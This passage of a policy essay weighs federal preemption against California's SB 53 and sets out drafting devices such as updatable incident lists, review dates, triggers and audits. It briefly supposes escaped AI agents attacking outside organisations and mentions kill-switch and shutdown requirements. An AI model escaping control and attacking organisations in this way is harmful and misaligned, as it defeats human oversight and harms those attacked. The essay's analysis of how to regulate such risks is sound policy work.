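Newsom wants Congress to adopt California's proposals or treat them as "a floor, not a ceiling". Whether a federal law lets states go further can matter a lot. To use invented numbers, suppose SB 53 provides 2 units of protection against catastrophe, and there is a 50 per cent chance that California replaces it with a law that provides 10. The expected protection is 6. A federal law that provides 4 is stronger than SB 53, but if it stops California from going further, protection stays at 4. If it sets a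 minimum instead, the expected protection rises to 7. A federal bill can exceed every existing state law and still leave people less protected than they would have been without it.

The November elections made a simple ban on state laws less likely. Wiblin writes in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. He thinks measures against the theft of model weights could win large majorities, and perhaps whistleblower protection, incident reporting and kill switches too. But overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted for a strong bill, it would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans.

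Trump could therefore refuse to sign a federal bill unless it preempts state AI laws. Catastrophic-risk advocates would be tempted to accept this if the bill contained all five consensus measures, but they should compare it with the laws California is likely to pass rather than the ones it has now.

Stronger federal proposals are also appearing. On 19 November three House members released an outline for AI safety legislation (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). On 30 November Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed letting the government block unsafe models and possibly making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a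 bill to do so (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Trump would probably veto any of these, but a bill that fails in 2027 could become the starting point for a law in 2029, much as SB 1047 did in California.

### Making a weak law easier to strengthen

Legislators who can pass only a modest law can still make it easier to improve, for example by letting officials update its definitions. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would have let the attorney general change the definition of a "large developer" by regulation (California State Assembly, 2025). Under the enacted law, a state department only recommends changes each year, and the legislature has to pass them. If the Office of Emergency Services had been able to add new kinds of incident, it could have started doing so soon after the breach, without waiting for a special session.

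A later administration could use the same power to weaken the law. Legislators could prevent this by letting officials add reportable incidents but not remove them. Companies would reasonably worry about an ever-growing list, so the law could require public comment and let the legislature cancel an addition.

A review date forces politicians to look at a law again. But reopening a law also gives its opponents another chance to weaken it. The EU, for example, used its Omnibus to postpone the rules for high-risk AI systems. The existing rules should therefore stay in force during a review. An expiry date is riskier, because if the legislature deadlocked, the law would lapse and leave the state with no rules.

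A trigger would bring in a stricter rule automatically after a specified event. SB 53 could, for example, have given developers 90 days after the first confirmed attack on an outside organisation by escaped agents to prove they can shut down their models. The stricter rule would then take effect if the legislature did nothing, whereas now its supporters have to pass a new bill. But a trigger gives companies another reason to hide the event, and a drafter in 2025 might well have picked the wrong event.

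Mandatory audits would also create firms with a financial reason to defend and extend the law, as subsidies did for solar power. But auditors would be paid for each audit whether or not it could catch a dangerous model, so the state would still have to set the standards.

The power to add types of reportable incidents seems the most valuable of these features for a modest bill. It places no burden on companies until officials use it, and it doesn't require anyone to predict the next accident. It would also have fixed the most serious known gap in SB 53.
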